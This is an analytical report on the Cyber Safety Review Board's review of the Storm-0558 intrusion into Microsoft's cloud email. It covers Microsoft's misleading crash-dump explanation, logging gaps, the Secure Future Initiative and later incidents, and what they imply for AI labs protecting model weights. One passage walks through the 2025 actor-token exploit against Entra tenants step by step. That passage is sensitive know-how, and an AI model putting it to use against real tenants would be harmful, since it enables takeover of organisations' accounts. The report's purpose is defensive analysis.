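- **Recommendation 1:** Microsoft's chief executive and board of directors should focus directly on security culture. They should publish a plan for reform with specific timelines and hold leaders at all levels accountable for carrying it out.
- **Recommendation 2:** Microsoft's leadership should consider giving new features lower priority until it has made substantial security improvements. In all cases it should assess and address security risks before releasing a feature.
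- **Recommendation 3:** Microsoft and all other cloud providers should take responsibility for their customers' security. Senior leaders should make security a business priority and create internal incentives for it.

The Board could not compel Microsoft to do any of this. It also did not define how to recognise an adequate culture. A customer can check whether Microsoft has published a plan and met its deadlines, but a company can meet many deadlines and still put uptime ahead of security the next time the two conflict.

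The Board quoted a 2002 email in which Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, told staff to choose security over new features, and concluded that Microsoft had drifted away from this ethos. The email is poor evidence of a decline because it does not show that Microsoft ever worked that way.

### The Board's sources and powers

The Board gathered information from 20 organisations, including five large cloud companies (Amazon Web Services, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Oracle), security companies such as CrowdStrike and Wiz, and government agencies from the United States, Britain and Canada. Three of the 20 were victims: the State Department, the Commerce Department and the office of Congressman Don Bacon. The list includes no former Microsoft employees, who might have described how the company set its priorities.

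More than 40 of the report's 179 footnotes consist only of the word "Anonymized", so readers cannot judge how well placed those sources were or whether several notes refer to the same one. This matters less for the main criticisms, because the Board's account of the halted rotation, the missing alerts and the inaccurate explanation comes largely from Microsoft, which had little reason to invent facts that embarrass it.

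The Board could not subpoena documents or witnesses, so it depended on voluntary cooperation. Its chair and deputy chair wrote that Microsoft had cooperated fully and that they believed it had answered every question to the best of its ability. But Microsoft could still withhold material. When asked about correcting one of its public statements, the company replied that describing its deliberations would disclose information protected by attorney-client privilege. A subpoena might not have overcome that objection, but it could have produced budgets, internal warnings and testimony from engineers.

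The news organisation ProPublica reported that the Board had no full-time staff or dedicated funding. Its 15 members, eight from government and seven from the private sector, were unpaid volunteers. The Board was part of the Department of Homeland Security, and its chair, Robert Silvers, was an under secretary there.

### Who took part and who stood aside

Twelve members took part in the Microsoft review, eight of them federal officials. According to ProPublica, three private-sector members recused themselves, including the Board's usual deputy chair, Google executive Heather Adkins. The FBI's member and two officials who worked for the National Cyber Director also stepped aside, and each agency sent one replacement.

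The department's rules required members to withdraw from a review if it examined the products of their employer or its competitors, or if they had a relevant financial interest. The rule about competitors clearly applied to Adkins. The department declined to explain why the government members had withdrawn.

Dmitri Alperovitch, the chairman of a policy organisation, served as deputy chair for this review. He had co-founded CrowdStrike, which competes with Microsoft in security software, and been its chief technology officer. This connection is relevant to the finding about Microsoft's culture, which depends on judgement, but it does not discredit the facts that Microsoft supplied.

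Federal officials had their own interest in the case because the government was both a victim and a major Microsoft customer. Senator Ron Wyden and other critics doubted that a board with a federal majority would hold agencies responsible for their own failures. The Board's seven grounds for its finding about Microsoft's culture all concern the company, but the Board also found that the government's security requirements for cloud services did not consistently include sound management of keys and tokens.

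### The SolarWinds review that never took place

President Joe Biden ordered the Board's creation in May 2021 and told it to begin by reviewing the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian intelligence had infiltrated an American software company. The hackers used malicious code and a flaw in a Microsoft product to steal information from several federal agencies. ProPublica found that the Board never carried out that review. Instead, the Department of Homeland Security had it examine Log4j, a widely used piece of software in which researchers had recently found a serious flaw.

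Silvers explained that others had already "closely studied" SolarWinds. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, initially found that the Board had not fulfilled the president's order. After the department objected, the auditors accepted the Log4j report and a secret White House review as substitutes. They had not seen the White House review, and the Log4j report mentioned SolarWinds only once outside its footnotes.

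ProPublica found that Microsoft had long known about the flaw in its product and refused to address it. A whistleblower from the company blamed a culture that put profit ahead of security. Microsoft did not dispute the whistleblower's account, but said that protecting customers was always its highest priority.

The Board's report lacks this kind of testimony from inside Microsoft. The testimony supports the verdict on culture because it concerns another product and an earlier attack, and describes a choice that people at Microsoft made knowingly. But it is one whistleblower's account, and no official investigation has tested it in public.

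Wyden thought real oversight might have prevented the 2023 intrusion. The department replied that the two cases were quite different and that a SolarWinds review would not necessarily have uncovered the later problems. Wyden's claim is hard to establish. The Board first met in 2022, and Storm-0558 may have taken the key in 2021. A review could have prevented the intrusion only by leading Microsoft to retire old keys, a practice unrelated to the flaw that the Russian hackers exploited.

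### Microsoft's testimony to Congress

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, appeared before the House Committee on Homeland Security on 13 June 2024. In written testimony quoted by the technology news site GeekWire, he accepted responsibility on Microsoft's behalf for "each and every one of the issues" the Board had raised. In it, he also apologized to those affected, according to CNN's *Microsoft president to Congress*. Smith (2024), in *Microsoft's work to strengthen cybersecurity protection*, described plans to make security part of performance reviews across the company, the kind of internal incentive the Board had recommended.

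The Record's *Microsoft president tells lawmakers 'red lines' needed for nation-state attacks* (2024) described Smith as sometimes accepting responsibility and sometimes deflecting criticism at the hearing. ProPublica had published its whistleblower story that morning. According to Tech Policy Press' *TRANSCRIPT*, Smith complained about the timing and said he had not yet had a chance to read the story.

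Smith also objected to the Board's membership, saying it was a mistake to include competitors of the company under review. He warned that other companies might cooperate less than Microsoft had. The recusals partly address his objection, since Adkins took no part in the Microsoft review. But the risk he warned about was real, because the Board had no subpoena power and relied on the companies it criticised to cooperate voluntarily.

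Microsoft's acceptance of responsibility is useful evidence that the Board's factual findings were correct, since the company had good reason to contest them if they were wrong. It is weaker evidence for the finding that its security culture was inadequate. Microsoft was facing Congress and had the US government among its largest customers, so it had strong reasons to apologise whether or not its executives agreed with that finding.

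### The Board's dismissal and the proposed successors

The Trump administration dismissed the members of the Board and every other advisory committee in the Department of Homeland Security in January 2025, according to the government technology publication MeriTalk. The department described the move as a way to cut costs, according to *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026). The dismissals ended the Board's unfinished review of Salt Typhoon, a Chinese-linked intrusion into US telecommunications networks.

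Four Democratic senators asked the department to restore the Board. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican who now chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, wanted a thorough review of its structure first, because it had no mechanism to prevent conflicts of interest. In *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?*, former member Jeff Greene (2025) argued for restoring the Board. He wrote that its structure was vital to US cybersecurity but that the administration could improve on the original design.

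As of late 2026, the department has named no new members. Two bills in Congress would create a successor:

| | Markey bill | ROOT CAUSE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | September 2026 | 17 November 2026 |
| Sponsors | Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat | Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat |
| Proposed body | An independent Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations | A National Cyber and AI Investigations Board within CISA |

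Markey's board would have technical staff, subpoena power, and five members appointed by the president with the Senate's consent. These features would correct several of the old Board's weaknesses. But *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a body that would mainly investigate attacks by AI agents on federal systems or critical infrastructure. If human hackers stole model weights from a cloud provider, the case might not qualify, though the board could perhaps investigate it through its authority to examine systemic vulnerabilities in the AI supply chain.

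DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* that the ROOT CAUSE Act followed a series of major technology outages, alongside related proposals to improve coordination between CISA and technology companies. Its board would belong to an agency that has had no permanent leader since January 2025. Both bills are in committee and will lapse if Congress does not pass them by 3 January.

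### What AI labs lose without an independent investigator

Companies now largely investigate themselves. When Microsoft's email service failed for most of a day in November 2026, Microsoft wrote the published account of the causes. In *Quo iisti CSRB?*, Rosenzweig (2026) considered such explanations self-serving, though perhaps accurate, and wanted an independent body to check them. Johnson noted that AI companies have similar control over investigations of their own incidents.

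If an intruder stole a signing key from the provider that hosts a lab's model weights, the lab could examine its own logs, hire experts and question the provider under its contract. It would have no comparable way to question the provider's competitors, its other customers or the intelligence agencies tracking the intruder. The Board spoke to all of these groups and could compare their accounts with Microsoft's.

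The Board also learned, four months before Microsoft told its customers, that the company's published explanation of the key theft was inaccurate. A lab deciding during those months whether to keep its weights with Microsoft would have relied on an explanation that Microsoft knew was wrong.

The Board offered labs limited protection even when it existed. It completed three reviews in nearly three years, and only the president, the homeland security secretary or the director of CISA could assign it a case. A lab could not have started a review itself after a theft, and a report seven months later would not have recovered the weights. The Board was useful to labs because it let them learn from intrusions at other organizations. They could learn, for example, to ask a provider how old its signing keys are and who gets an alert when one is overdue for replacement.

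## What customers could see and what Microsoft told them

A cloud customer can learn of an intrusion from its own records, or from its provider if the provider's account is accurate and timely. Most of Storm-0558's victims could check little for themselves, so they had to rely on what Microsoft told them.

### How the State Department noticed

Microsoft's email service can keep a log, called MailItemsAccessed, that records each time someone opens an item in a mailbox and which application opened it. In 2023 government customers could get this log only with a premium G5 licence, which the State Department had bought.

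The department's security staff had spent three years dealing with suspicious access to mailboxes. They used the log to list every application that normally read the department's mail, and wrote rules, including one called "Big Yellow Taxi", that raised an alert when activity departed from the usual pattern. The intruders were detected because they used an application that did not normally open mail there, according to CISA's *Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online* (2023).

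Staff noticed anomalies on 15 June 2023, and the rule produced several alerts the next day, a Friday. The activity could have been innocent, and the rule had raised false alarms before. The department rated the event as moderate but investigated anyway, and contacted Microsoft that Friday. By Monday it had confirmed the intrusion.

To detect the intrusion, customers who bought the MailItemsAccessed log also needed staff who could analyse it. The Cyber Safety Review Board heard that few organisations did so in detail, because the log is so large, and that smaller ones would find it difficult. Even skilled staff would probably have missed the intrusion without this log, because CISA and the FBI knew of no other that would have revealed it. CISA later imitated Storm-0558's method of downloading email and concluded that the group could not have avoided leaving entries in MailItemsAccessed, wherever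 Microsoft was keeping that log.

### Why a forged token looks like a normal login

Because Storm-0558 made its tokens on its own machines, Microsoft's identity system had no record of issuing them. The email service accepted the tokens and recorded their use under the names of real employees, so to customers it looked as if those employees were reading email.

Each forged token carried an identifier for the 2016 key, which Microsoft's identity system no longer used to sign anything, so any new token with that identifier was suspect. But Wiz found that most application owners do not log the token or the key that signed it. To spot the forgeries, they would also have needed to know which key to look for, and Microsoft published the key's fingerprint only after the intrusion.

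The State Department's Big Yellow Taxi rule worked because it checked activity after login. The department could see that an unfamiliar application was reading its mail, but not that somebody had stolen a Microsoft signing key. Microsoft took another ten days to discover the theft. An intruder who imitated one of the department's usual applications might not have triggered the rule.

### The victims who could not look back

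The Commerce Department did not have the premium licence. Microsoft told the department on 23 June, a week after the State Department's report, that it was also a victim. Microsoft first reported that the group had entered the department's email and taken data on 21 June. Audit logs that Microsoft supplied later showed access from 6 June.

Commerce asked for the relevant logs, and Microsoft switched on premium logging, which recorded only activity from then on. Microsoft could not provide earlier MailItemsAccessed entries because it had not collected them for a customer without the licence.

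Microsoft told Commerce that some of its information came from logs that its internal teams used to monitor attackers. Commerce wanted to see those logs so it could assess the incident itself, including any effect on its subordinate bureaus. Microsoft shared parts of the department's audit logs and a list of internet addresses to search for. The Board found that gaps in the information kept Commerce from fully assessing the incident.

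Commerce therefore lacked some evidence because nobody had recorded it and some because Microsoft did not share it. Buying a better licence in advance would have solved the first problem. Solving the second would have required a contract that entitled Commerce to the provider's records, or a more forthcoming provider.

British victims also lacked the premium logs, so the UK's National Cyber Security Centre could not verify what Microsoft said about earlier activity. Microsoft initially reported three affected accounts in Britain, then found more victims. The number of emails the group took from them remains unknown.

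Microsoft also had trouble reaching individuals. It sent text messages, emails and alerts through its authenticator app, but some victims took them for spam. Congressman Don Bacon received an email advising him to change his password, thought it might be fraudulent, and changed the password without using the link in the email. He did not learn that someone had broken into his account until the FBI contacted him a month later. The FBI eventually arranged to notify every account owner it had identified.

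### What Microsoft could not see

After Microsoft revoked the stolen key, it could trace Storm-0558's use of it quite well. The group kept trying to sign requests with the key, and because no legitimate system was using it, every attempt was evidence of the group's activity. Microsoft believes it found the exact number of people the group targeted.

Microsoft had no logs showing when or how the key was stolen, which it blamed on its log retention policies. In *Storm-0558 Update*, Wiz inferred that Microsoft could only partly account for the group's activity in its network between April 2021 and May 2023. Wiz also asked whether Microsoft had the records to rule out forged tokens for services other than email, or had merely not observed any.

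To address this gap, the Board's fifth recommendation is that providers log all access to their signing keys and to the systems that hold them, and keep these logs for as long as a key is in use and at least two years after it expires. Ten years or more may be appropriate for some valuable logs.

The two-year minimum might not have been enough here. The certificate for the 2016 key expired in April 2021, so a provider counting from that date could have deleted the logs in April 2023, two months before the State Department reported the intrusion. A safer rule would start the two years when the provider's services stop accepting the key.

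### The crash-dump explanation

On 6 September 2023, Microsoft announced that its technical investigation had concluded and published an account of how the key had probably escaped:

1. In April 2021 the system that signed consumer tokens crashed and produced a crash dump, a file containing a snapshot of the crashed program.
2. The dump should not have included the signing key, but did because of a race condition, a bug that depends on the timing of events.
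3. Microsoft's scans failed to detect the key, and staff moved the dump from the isolated production network to a debugging environment on the corporate network.
4. Storm-0558 later compromised an engineer's account that had access to this environment.

Microsoft admitted that it had no logs of the group taking the file, and called this theft only "the most probable mechanism". But it presented the existence of a dump containing the key as a finding of its investigation, when it had not found such a dump and had at most worked out that such a leak was technically possible.

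Others repeated Microsoft's account. TechTarget's *How Storm 0558 hackers stole an MSA key from Microsoft* reported that the key had been "accidentally lurking" in the debugging environment, and added a note when Microsoft issued its correction. Wiz praised Microsoft's transparency but asked whether the group had obtained the key this way and doubted that anyone would ever know.

Exactly when Microsoft realised the post was inaccurate is not public. When it admitted the error to the Board in November 2023, it said it was considering an update. It also told the Board early in the review that the errors were "not material". After several written questions from the Board, it promised on 5 March 2024 to publish a correction "in the near future", and published it a week later.

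The addendum of 12 March 2024 stated that Microsoft had not found a crash dump containing the key. It also changed two supporting details in the post. The race condition affected whether a dump could leave the secure environment, not whether it could contain the key. Microsoft's rules at the time did not prohibit moving dumps out of that environment, but doing so was not standard practice, although the post had indicated that it was.

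Microsoft's leading hypothesis was still that operational errors had caused a leak, so it had not entirely abandoned the crash dump theory. But the Board reported that Microsoft no longer considered a crash dump more likely than other explanations. Both statements can be true only if "operational errors" also covers leaks that didn't involve a crash dump.

Microsoft was too confident in its September post, but it had been too cautious in June. It delayed contacting CISA because it did not yet know the root cause and was reluctant to share data until it was more certain. CISA contacted Microsoft instead. Providers face a dilemma during an investigation because early statements are often wrong and late ones are less useful. The Board said providers should report early and state what they do not know as well as what they do.

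### Whether the error mattered to customers

Brad Smith defended the delay at the House hearing in June 2024. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Microsoft President Testifies on Past Security Failures* (2024), he said Microsoft's hypothesis had changed, but not in a way that gave anyone "useful or actionable information". Representative Clay Higgins replied that this answer "does not encourage trust". Smith said people inside Microsoft had had the same conversation.

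Smith's defence has some merit. The correction did not change the number of known victims or reveal a setting that customers could have changed to protect themselves. The Board did not identify any customer that lost data because of the error.

Customers also use explanations like Microsoft's to decide how far back to search their logs. In September 2023 Wiz advised organisations to search back to April 2021, a date taken from Microsoft's account of the crash. Without that account, there was no firm reason to start in 2021, because the key had existed since 2016. When it described the leak, Microsoft also assured readers three times that "this issue has been corrected". The repairs were worthwhile, but Microsoft could not show that they closed the route the thief had used.

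A customer judging its future risk should worry more about a stolen key if the provider doesn't know how it was taken. If a provider knows that a key leaked in a crash dump, it can search for other dumps, stop the signing system from putting keys in them, and estimate when the exposure began. The customer can ask for evidence of each step. If the route is unknown, replacing the key makes the stolen copy useless, but the thief may be able to steal the new one the same way. The provider also cannot say with confidence what else the thief took.

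Microsoft tried to prevent another theft without knowing how the first had happened. It assigned teams to each of its 46 hypotheses and asked them to prove how the theft had happened, that it could no longer happen that way, and that Microsoft would detect it if it did. This sensible method can protect customers even if nobody ever identifies the right hypothesis, but only if that hypothesis is on the list. Customers could see neither the list nor the results. From September to March, they had reason to think that Microsoft had found one probable route and closed it.

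The date of the theft was uncertain, and Microsoft had no direct evidence that it took place in 2021. Smith told Congress that he thought the group had kept the key "in storage" until it was ready to use it. He was answering people who thought that a theft in 2021 must have given the group two years of access, and he may be right.

### The recommendations and their uptake

Seven of the Board's recommendations to cloud providers concern logging and disclosure. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *A Cascade of Security Failures* (2025), Smith testified that Microsoft was acting on all 16 recommendations that applied to it, including these seven. His testimony was a commitment and does not prove that Microsoft completed the work. The clearest public evidence of change is in free logging, longer log retention and the disclosure of cloud flaws.

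| Recommendation | What it asks of cloud providers | Evidence of uptake by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Include security logs in the basic service | Microsoft has made many premium logs standard |
| 5 | Log access to signing keys and keep the logs for years | Microsoft's 2024 commitment |
| 10 | Agree a minimum standard with CISA: free logs of all access to customer data, including the provider's own, kept for six months | Microsoft keeps standard audit logs for 180 days |
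| 14 | Report suspected state-backed attacks on their systems to the US government, even if no law requires it | Microsoft's 2024 commitment |
| 15 | State what they know and do not know early in an investigation | Microsoft's 2024 commitment |
| 16 | Promptly correct significant errors in public statements | Microsoft's 2024 commitment |
| 17 | Publish all vulnerabilities, including those that customers need not fix | Microsoft has published many since June 2024 |

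Microsoft announced the logging changes in July 2023, well before the Board reported. Customers with standard licences would get detailed logs of email access and more than 30 other types of log data, according to Directions on Microsoft (2023). Microsoft would also keep their logs for 180 days by default instead of 90. After a six-month pilot, CISA announced in February 2024 that the expanded logs were becoming available to all federal agencies using Microsoft's audit service, whatever their licence. HandsOnTek's *Microsoft Purview compliance portal* gave a release date of June 2024 for standard customers generally.

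Some of the new logs need manual setup. Administrators who had customised a mailbox's audit settings had to add MailItemsAccessed by hand, according to a notice from Microsoft (2024). Microsoft also left logs of users' searches off by default, though it strongly recommended turning them on. Customers still pay extra to keep logs for longer.

If these changes had been in place in 2023, Commerce could have looked back to 6 June and earlier. A 180-day limit would have covered all the known mailbox access, which began in mid-May, but not the two years during which Wiz thought the group might have held the key.

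The flaw disclosures use the CVE system, a public catalogue that gives each software vulnerability an identifier. According to Microsoft's *Anatomy of a cloud service security update* (2022), the system's rules changed in 2019 to allow identifiers for cloud flaws that customers or other parties had to help fix. A provider could therefore repair a serious flaw on its own servers without listing it. In *Toward greater transparency* (2024), Microsoft announced that it would issue identifiers for cloud flaws even when customers did not need to act.

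The practice continued in May 2026, when Microsoft published eight critical advisories for cloud services, including its identity system Entra ID. Five had the maximum severity score of 10, according to Security Point Break's *Microsoft Quietly Patches 8 Critical Cloud Vulnerabilities* (2026). An undated University of Hong Kong security alert, *Critical 10/10 Microsoft Cloud Security Vulnerability Confirmed*, describes Google as similarly transparent. The catalogue's newer rules require identifiers for flaws that could cause significant harm, whether or not customers have to act, according to the security blog avleonov. These rules are narrower than the Board's request, which covered every vulnerability.

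These records let customers see which parts of a provider's service have had serious flaws. Counting the records is a poor way to compare providers, because a company that discloses more will look less secure. Customers also have to trust that the flaws were repaired. TechBriefly's *Microsoft confirms critical cloud vulnerabilities no action needed* (2025) reported that Microsoft described several cloud flaws as "fully mitigated", but the repaired software runs on Microsoft's machines, where customers cannot inspect it.

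### An AI lab in the Commerce Department's position

Suppose an intruder forges tokens for the storage service that holds a lab's model weights, and the lab has only basic logs. If the provider noticed and called, the lab, like Commerce, would learn that it was a victim, receive some of the provider's records and a list of suspicious addresses, and be able to watch for new access.

The lab could not establish for itself when the intruder first got in, which files they opened, or whether they copied a whole model, so an error in the provider's first account could be serious. If the provider dated the first access to 21 June, a model the lab had deleted from that storage on 15 June would seem safe. If the provider later changed the date to 6 June, as Microsoft did for Commerce, the lab would have to consider that model exposed.

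The lab could avoid part of this problem by preparing as the State Department did. Few people and programs should normally read a lab's weights, so a list of expected readers should be shorter and more stable than one for a department's email. The lab would need to confirm that its storage service logs every file read, because the Board found that cloud providers did not offer such logs for every type of critical business data. It could also copy the logs out of the cloud and keep them longer than the provider does. CISA described this as one way for federal agencies to meet their retention rule, which requires 12 months of readily available logs and 18 more in an archive.

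Contracts could help with the records that only the provider holds. CISA advised customers to seek terms that cover monitoring of the systems the provider manages and of the provider's own activity on the customer's network. It also advised them to seek terms that cover notification of both suspected and confirmed intrusions. A duty to report suspicions matters because Microsoft held back information from CISA while Microsoft was still uncertain about it.

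Even with complete logs of its own storage, the lab could not find out how the intruder had obtained the signing key. Any such evidence would be in the provider's systems, and Microsoft had not kept it.

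## Whether the findings apply to other cloud providers and to the present

The Cyber Safety Review Board finished its report in March 2024 and examined only Microsoft in depth. An AI lab choosing where to keep its weights in late 2026 has to judge whether Microsoft still has the weaknesses the Board found, and whether Amazon, Google and Oracle have similar ones. Microsoft may have repaired faults that a competitor still has, so these are separate questions.

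### What Microsoft reports having changed

Microsoft announced the Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security programme, in November 2023. As part of the programme, Microsoft moved its signing keys to hardware security modules in both its public and US government clouds, according to its *SFI September 2024 progress report* (2024).

Microsoft then moved the software that uses the keys to machines that use confidential computing. It had moved its consumer signing service by April 2025, and it reports that about 95% of Entra's signing machines used confidential computing by November 2025.

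Storm-0558 reached organisations' mailboxes because email developers relied on libraries that left out a check. In September 2024 Microsoft's standard libraries were checking more than 73% of the Entra tokens used by its own applications, according to TechTarget. A year later the share was above 94%. The other figures below come from Microsoft's progress reports of April 2025, November 2025 and July 2026, and from its 2026 Portuguese press release.

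| Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Entra tokens checked by standard libraries | More than 73% (September 2024) | More than 94% (November 2025) |
| Isolation of credentials between Microsoft's environments | About 94% (April 2025) | 98.7% (July 2026) |
| Users and devices with multifactor login | 99.6% (November 2025) | 99.97%, all phishing-resistant (July 2026) |
| Automated detections of suspicious activity | More than 250 (November 2025) | More than 350 (July 2026) |
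| Engineering effort | Equivalent of 34,000 engineers for 11 months (April 2025) | Equivalent of 35,000 engineers (February 2026) |

These are large improvements, but an average is a poor guide to what a skilled intruder can do. Storm-0558 needed one old key and one service with a missing check. A similar group would look for the services that handle the remaining 6% of tokens. The staffing figures measure effort, and Microsoft does not show how many of these people worked on identity.

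Microsoft also tied part of its executives' pay to security. Brad Smith told Congress in June 2024 that a third of the individual-performance part of senior executives' bonuses would depend on cybersecurity. That year the chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked the directors to cut his cash bonus to reflect his accountability for security, and they roughly halved it, to $5.2 million. His total pay still rose 63% to $79.1 million, according to the company's 2024 proxy statement, because most of it was in stock. The bonus rule gives executives a financial reason to care about security, but a small one compared with the value of their shares.

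### How far outsiders can check these figures

Nearly all of these figures come from Microsoft. Outsiders can partly verify key rotation by comparing copies of Microsoft's published key list from different dates, as Wiz did for the 2016 key. The list does not show where Microsoft keeps the matching private keys or who can access them.

Microsoft also grades its own progress. Its *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three objectives as having reached their target, three as close and twelve as having made significant progress. The November 2025 summary listed 29 objectives, so if the total has stayed about the same, about eleven had made less progress. In April 2025 Microsoft described five of 28 objectives as nearly complete, so the number complete or nearly complete has barely changed in 15 months. Microsoft sometimes widens what it measures, which would keep that number lower. The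 modest results make its self-assessment more believable than a perfect score would, but they also mean that much of the programme is unfinished more than two and a half years after it began.

Logging is one of the unfinished parts, and its shortcomings hampered Microsoft's investigation of the key theft. In November 2025, just over 72% of Microsoft's services complied with its standard log format, and six of the seven main categories of security log met its two-year minimum for retention. Two years might still be too short to trace a theft like the one suspected in 2021.

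### The Midnight Blizzard intrusion

In late November 2023, soon after Microsoft announced the programme, another state-backed group broke in. Midnight Blizzard, which the US government attributes to Russia's foreign intelligence service, tried common passwords against many accounts, a technique called password spraying. One password worked on an old account in a test tenant. The group used that account's permissions to get into Microsoft's corporate email and read the mail of senior leaders and of staff in the security and legal departments. Microsoft (2024) disclosed on 19 January that the group was initially looking for what Microsoft knew about it.

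At that point Microsoft had no evidence that the group had reached source code, production systems or customers' environments. Microsoft (2024) later reported that by March the group had used secrets from the stolen emails to enter some source code repositories and internal systems. Microsoft still had no evidence that the group had compromised the systems it hosts for customers.

Some customers were still exposed because they had emailed passwords or similar secrets to Microsoft. The group had also taken correspondence between Microsoft and federal agencies, according to *ED 24-02*, a US emergency directive reproduced by CSIAC, a Defense Department information centre. A provider's support mailbox can therefore give attackers a way into a customer's systems even when the cloud platform is not breached.

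The Board counted this intrusion against Microsoft. It resembles the Storm-0558 case in one respect, because both groups exploited something old that Microsoft had stopped maintaining. But the attack began within weeks of the programme's launch, so it is evidence about Microsoft as it was in 2023 and cannot show whether the programme worked.

Microsoft handled the aftermath better than it had in 2023. Its own security team found the intruders after about six weeks, and the company told the public a week later. When the facts changed, it published an update within two months, whereas it had left the crash-dump explanation uncorrected for six months.

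Microsoft also promised to apply its current security standards to old systems immediately, "even when these changes might cause disruption to existing business processes". In 2021 it did the opposite when it stopped rotating keys after an outage. Some later work fits the promise, such as the retirement of another 560,000 unused or ageing tenants, which Microsoft reported in November 2025. Midnight Blizzard had first got in through a tenant of this kind.

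### The actor-token flaw

A discovery in July 2025 is a better test, because the programme had by then been running for 20 months. Dirk-jan Mollema, a Dutch security researcher, was preparing conference talks when he found that he could take control of almost any organisation's Entra tenant. Mollema (2025), in *One Token to rule them all*, explained how it worked:

1. He requested an Actor token in his own test tenant. Microsoft's services use these tokens when one of them needs to act for a user while talking to another. Entra signs the token, which is valid for 24 hours.
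2. He wrapped the Actor token in a second token that named the user he wanted to impersonate. By design nobody signs this outer token, so he could write whatever he liked in it.
3. In the outer token he replaced his own tenant's identifier with that of another tenant, and named a user there.
4. He sent it to Azure AD Graph, an old interface for managing accounts. The interface accepted the Actor token but did not check that it came from the same tenant as the user.
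5. He could then name one of the tenant's top administrators and do anything that person could do through the interface.

Mollema tried this only on tenants he had legitimate access to. An attacker would have needed a user's internal number, but Microsoft assigned these in sequence, and Mollema estimated that guessing one would take minutes to hours. Guest accounts offered a faster way, because when an organisation invites an outside guest, its tenant stores the guest's number from their home tenant. An attacker could have read the guest list in one tenant, moved to the guests' home tenants and repeated the process. Mollema calculated that a single Actor token could have yielded the information needed to compromise most of the world's tenants within minutes.

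This flaw could have exposed stored files and rented machines as well as email, because an administrator could grant themselves rights over anything the organisation kept in Azure. Wiz's analysis of the 2016 key had not established that the key could lead to such access.

Reading a tenant's directory through the flaw left no trace the victim could see, because Microsoft did not log the issuing of Actor tokens and the old interface did not log requests. Changes usually appeared in the audit log, but under the name of a real administrator. Those entries also carried the display name of a Microsoft service such as Exchange, and Mollema published a search for this mismatch.

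MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241* (2025), the flaw's official record, gives it the maximum severity score of 10. Microsoft found no sign of abuse in its internal telemetry. This is reassuring only to the extent that the telemetry could have recorded abuse, which customers cannot judge for themselves.

Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July. Microsoft asked him to stop testing the next day, released a worldwide fix on 17 July and added further restrictions on 6 August. Repairing every tenant in three days showed good emergency procedures. But in its public notice of 4 September, Microsoft said only that customers did not need to do anything. SecurityWeek argued that such a notice can create a false sense of security. Customers who wanted to search their logs for past abuse had to wait until Mollema published his article on 17 September.

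This case closely resembles Storm-0558. In both, an identity system accepted a properly signed token where it should not have been valid, because one service left out a check, and victims had little or no record of how the token was used. Practical 365 pointed out that the flaw in this case went undetected throughout the Secure Future Initiative.

This does not show that Microsoft's priorities were still wrong. Tom Gallagher, who runs its security response centre, told The Stack (2025) that the company was already retiring this protocol and sped up the work after Mollema's report. A week before the report, one of Microsoft's deputy security chiefs had written that it had dealt with more than 1,000 cases in which internal applications held this kind of excessive access. Microsoft therefore had people removing a design it knew was unsafe, whereas in 2021 it had known about an ageing key and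 let the work lapse. Mollema complained that Microsoft would not disclose how many services still used the tokens. The episode is good evidence that Microsoft had more old identity code than it could clear in two years, but weaker evidence about its culture.

Microsoft's separate clouds for national governments use their own signing keys, so Mollema thought it unlikely that a token from the public cloud would have worked there, though he could not test this. He suspected that the attack would have worked between tenants within the same national cloud.

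### Support engineers in China

Storm-0558 and Midnight Blizzard broke in from outside, but in July 2025 ProPublica reported that for nearly a decade Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain sensitive computer systems for the US Defense Department.

The department requires people who handle such data to be US citizens or permanent residents, depending on its sensitivity. Microsoft satisfied the rule by hiring "digital escorts", US citizens with security clearances who supervised the foreign engineers. ProPublica found that these escorts often lacked the technical expertise to tell whether an engineer's work was safe, which made them a weak safeguard against malicious commands.

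Microsoft said it had told the government about the arrangement. But ProPublica obtained a security plan that Microsoft had submitted to the department, and the plan mentioned neither the company's operations in China nor foreign engineers. According to ProPublica, Pentagon officials under three presidents did not notice the practice. Microsoft also confirmed to ProPublica that it had used escorts similarly in its Government Community Cloud, which serves other parts of the government.

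Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers for the Defense Department within days of the first report. It declined to say whether engineers in other foreign countries would replace them, or whether it would keep using escorts. The Pentagon then banned all its technology suppliers from using China-based staff on its systems and required them to keep records of maintenance by other foreign engineers, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon bans tech vendors from using China-based personnel following a ProPublica investigation* (2025).

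Nobody has shown that any of these engineers stole or damaged anything. *Microsoft*, an article on the German technology site heise online, said shortly after the disclosure that it was not yet known whether anyone had used the arrangement to spy. An engineer's nationality or location is not evidence of disloyalty, although the Chinese state has more power over people who live in China.

In this case, Microsoft met the citizenship rule on paper but left the underlying risk in place, and it left the most important fact out of its plan. This supports the Board's criticism of Microsoft's culture with evidence from a different part of the company. The practice began long before the Secure Future Initiative, but it continued through the programme's first 20 months and ended only after journalists exposed it. A company-wide review of who could reach sensitive systems should have led Microsoft to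 question the practice.

The Pentagon did not know who was maintaining its systems, even though it had unusual leverage over its provider, a strict rule and a written plan to read. An AI lab is unlikely to know more about its provider's support staff unless it asks specifically where they work, what they can access and who supervises them.

### Google, Amazon and Oracle since the review

The Board based its comparison of Microsoft with its competitors on what those companies told it about their identity systems. Later events have tested other parts of their clouds.

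In March 2025, a hacker offered for sale what they described as six million records from Oracle's cloud login servers. Oracle denied that anyone had breached Oracle Cloud. In April it told customers that a hacker had taken user names from two obsolete servers, but said that these had never been part of Oracle Cloud Infrastructure, its current platform, and that the passwords on them were encrypted or scrambled. CISA still advised organisations to reset any passwords the incident might have exposed and to check their programs for passwords that staff had written into them.

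Oracle's account is consistent with the Board's description of Oracle's current design, in which each customer signs requests with its own keys. But the incident suggests that Microsoft was not the only provider with neglected old systems. Oracle's denial also depended on which of its products counted as "Oracle Cloud", a distinction that customers could easily miss. Oracle was less candid about the incident than Microsoft was about Midnight Blizzard.

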